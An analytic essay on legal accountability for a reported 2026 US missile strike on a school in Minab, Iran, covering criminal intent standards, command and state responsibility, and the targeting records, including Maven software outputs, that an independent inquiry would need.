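In criminal law, a negligent officer fails to notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed, while a reckless one knows about a serious risk and takes it without good reason. Someone who simply trusted the database was at most negligent. The reported warnings could make a commander's mistake reckless, but a prosecutor would still have to prove which risk the commander knew about. A warning that a whole list is out of date is much vaguer than a warning that one building may be a school.

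International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough to convict. The UN's Yugoslavia tribunal accepted that it was in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general convicted over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so an officer who sincerely believed that the school was a naval building would have a strong defence there. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined that court, and the United States could veto a Security Council referral.

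The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. Sources differ on which crime the mission found. Shalev and YAC News quote it as finding an "indiscriminate attack", whereas EconoTimes quotes a finding that US forces made a civilian object the target. The latter would be harder to prove against someone who thought the building was military.

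In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the lawyer Gabor Rona (2026) does not dismiss the finding, but he says the mission could have done more to make its case convincing. One difficulty is that an indiscriminate attack is usually one not aimed at a specific military target, whereas these missiles precisely hit a building that planners had apparently mistaken for one. The mission also had to work without American evidence, because it wrote to Washington three times and got no answer.

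Command responsibility makes commanders liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. It applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone below the commanders made an honest mistake, the commanders can be liable only for their own decisions, such as approving the list after a warning. American practice suggests that prosecutions are unlikely. After the 2015 airstrike on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none of them with a crime.

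State responsibility is the most promising route because it does not require a guilty individual. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation if they failed to take feasible precautions. Amnesty believes they failed to do so at Minab. The families would still struggle to enforce this in court. In 1992 an American appeals court dismissed a suit by relatives of passengers on Iran Air 655 against the United States and companies that had built the Aegis system. A suit against Palantir could be dismissed on the same grounds. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the Iran Air passengers' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

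### The records an inquiry needs

*America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) argues that the Pentagon should have to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened after grave harm to civilians. An auditor could do little without records from before the strike. The open questions about Minab show which ones an army should keep:

| Step | How well established | Record that would settle it |
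|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Partly stated by Cooper, and found by the UN mission | Coordinates loaded into each missile |
| An analyst noted the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials | The note, and a list of everyone who opened it |
| The picture was seven years old | Press reports | The picture on file, and any newer one available |
| Commanders bypassed warnings | Unnamed officials | Each warning, who read it, and the reply |
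| Maven recommended the site | Unnamed officials; Palantir disputes fault | Maven's output, with the software version |
| Nobody from civilian protection reviewed it | Unnamed officials | The list of people who received the file |
| A person approved the strike | General policy, and Petraeus's opinion | The name, the time, and a copy of the screen |

The log should include a copy of the screen as the reviewer saw it. Someone will correct the database after a wrongful attack, and a screen rebuilt from the corrected data would include a school that the reviewer never saw. The log should also record how long each person had the file open and which pictures they looked at. It needs the orders about pace and the number of targets waiting too, because without them those times would make a hurried reviewer look careless.

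Detailed logs would be valuable to an enemy, and people who know that a court may see every click may word their entries to protect themselves. An army can reduce the first risk by keeping the full log secret and publishing a summary without its sources. About two dozen senators have asked for this kind of unclassified account of Minab. The second risk is harder to remove, but automatic records of what people opened leave less room for defensive writing than a comment box does.

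Someone outside the command should hold a copy of the records that nobody can edit, and should freeze it as soon as there is a credible report of civilian deaths. The copy must include the software, because Maven has changed dozens of times since February. Unless somebody kept the version in use on the day of the attack, investigators cannot run it on the old entry for Minab to see what the staff saw.
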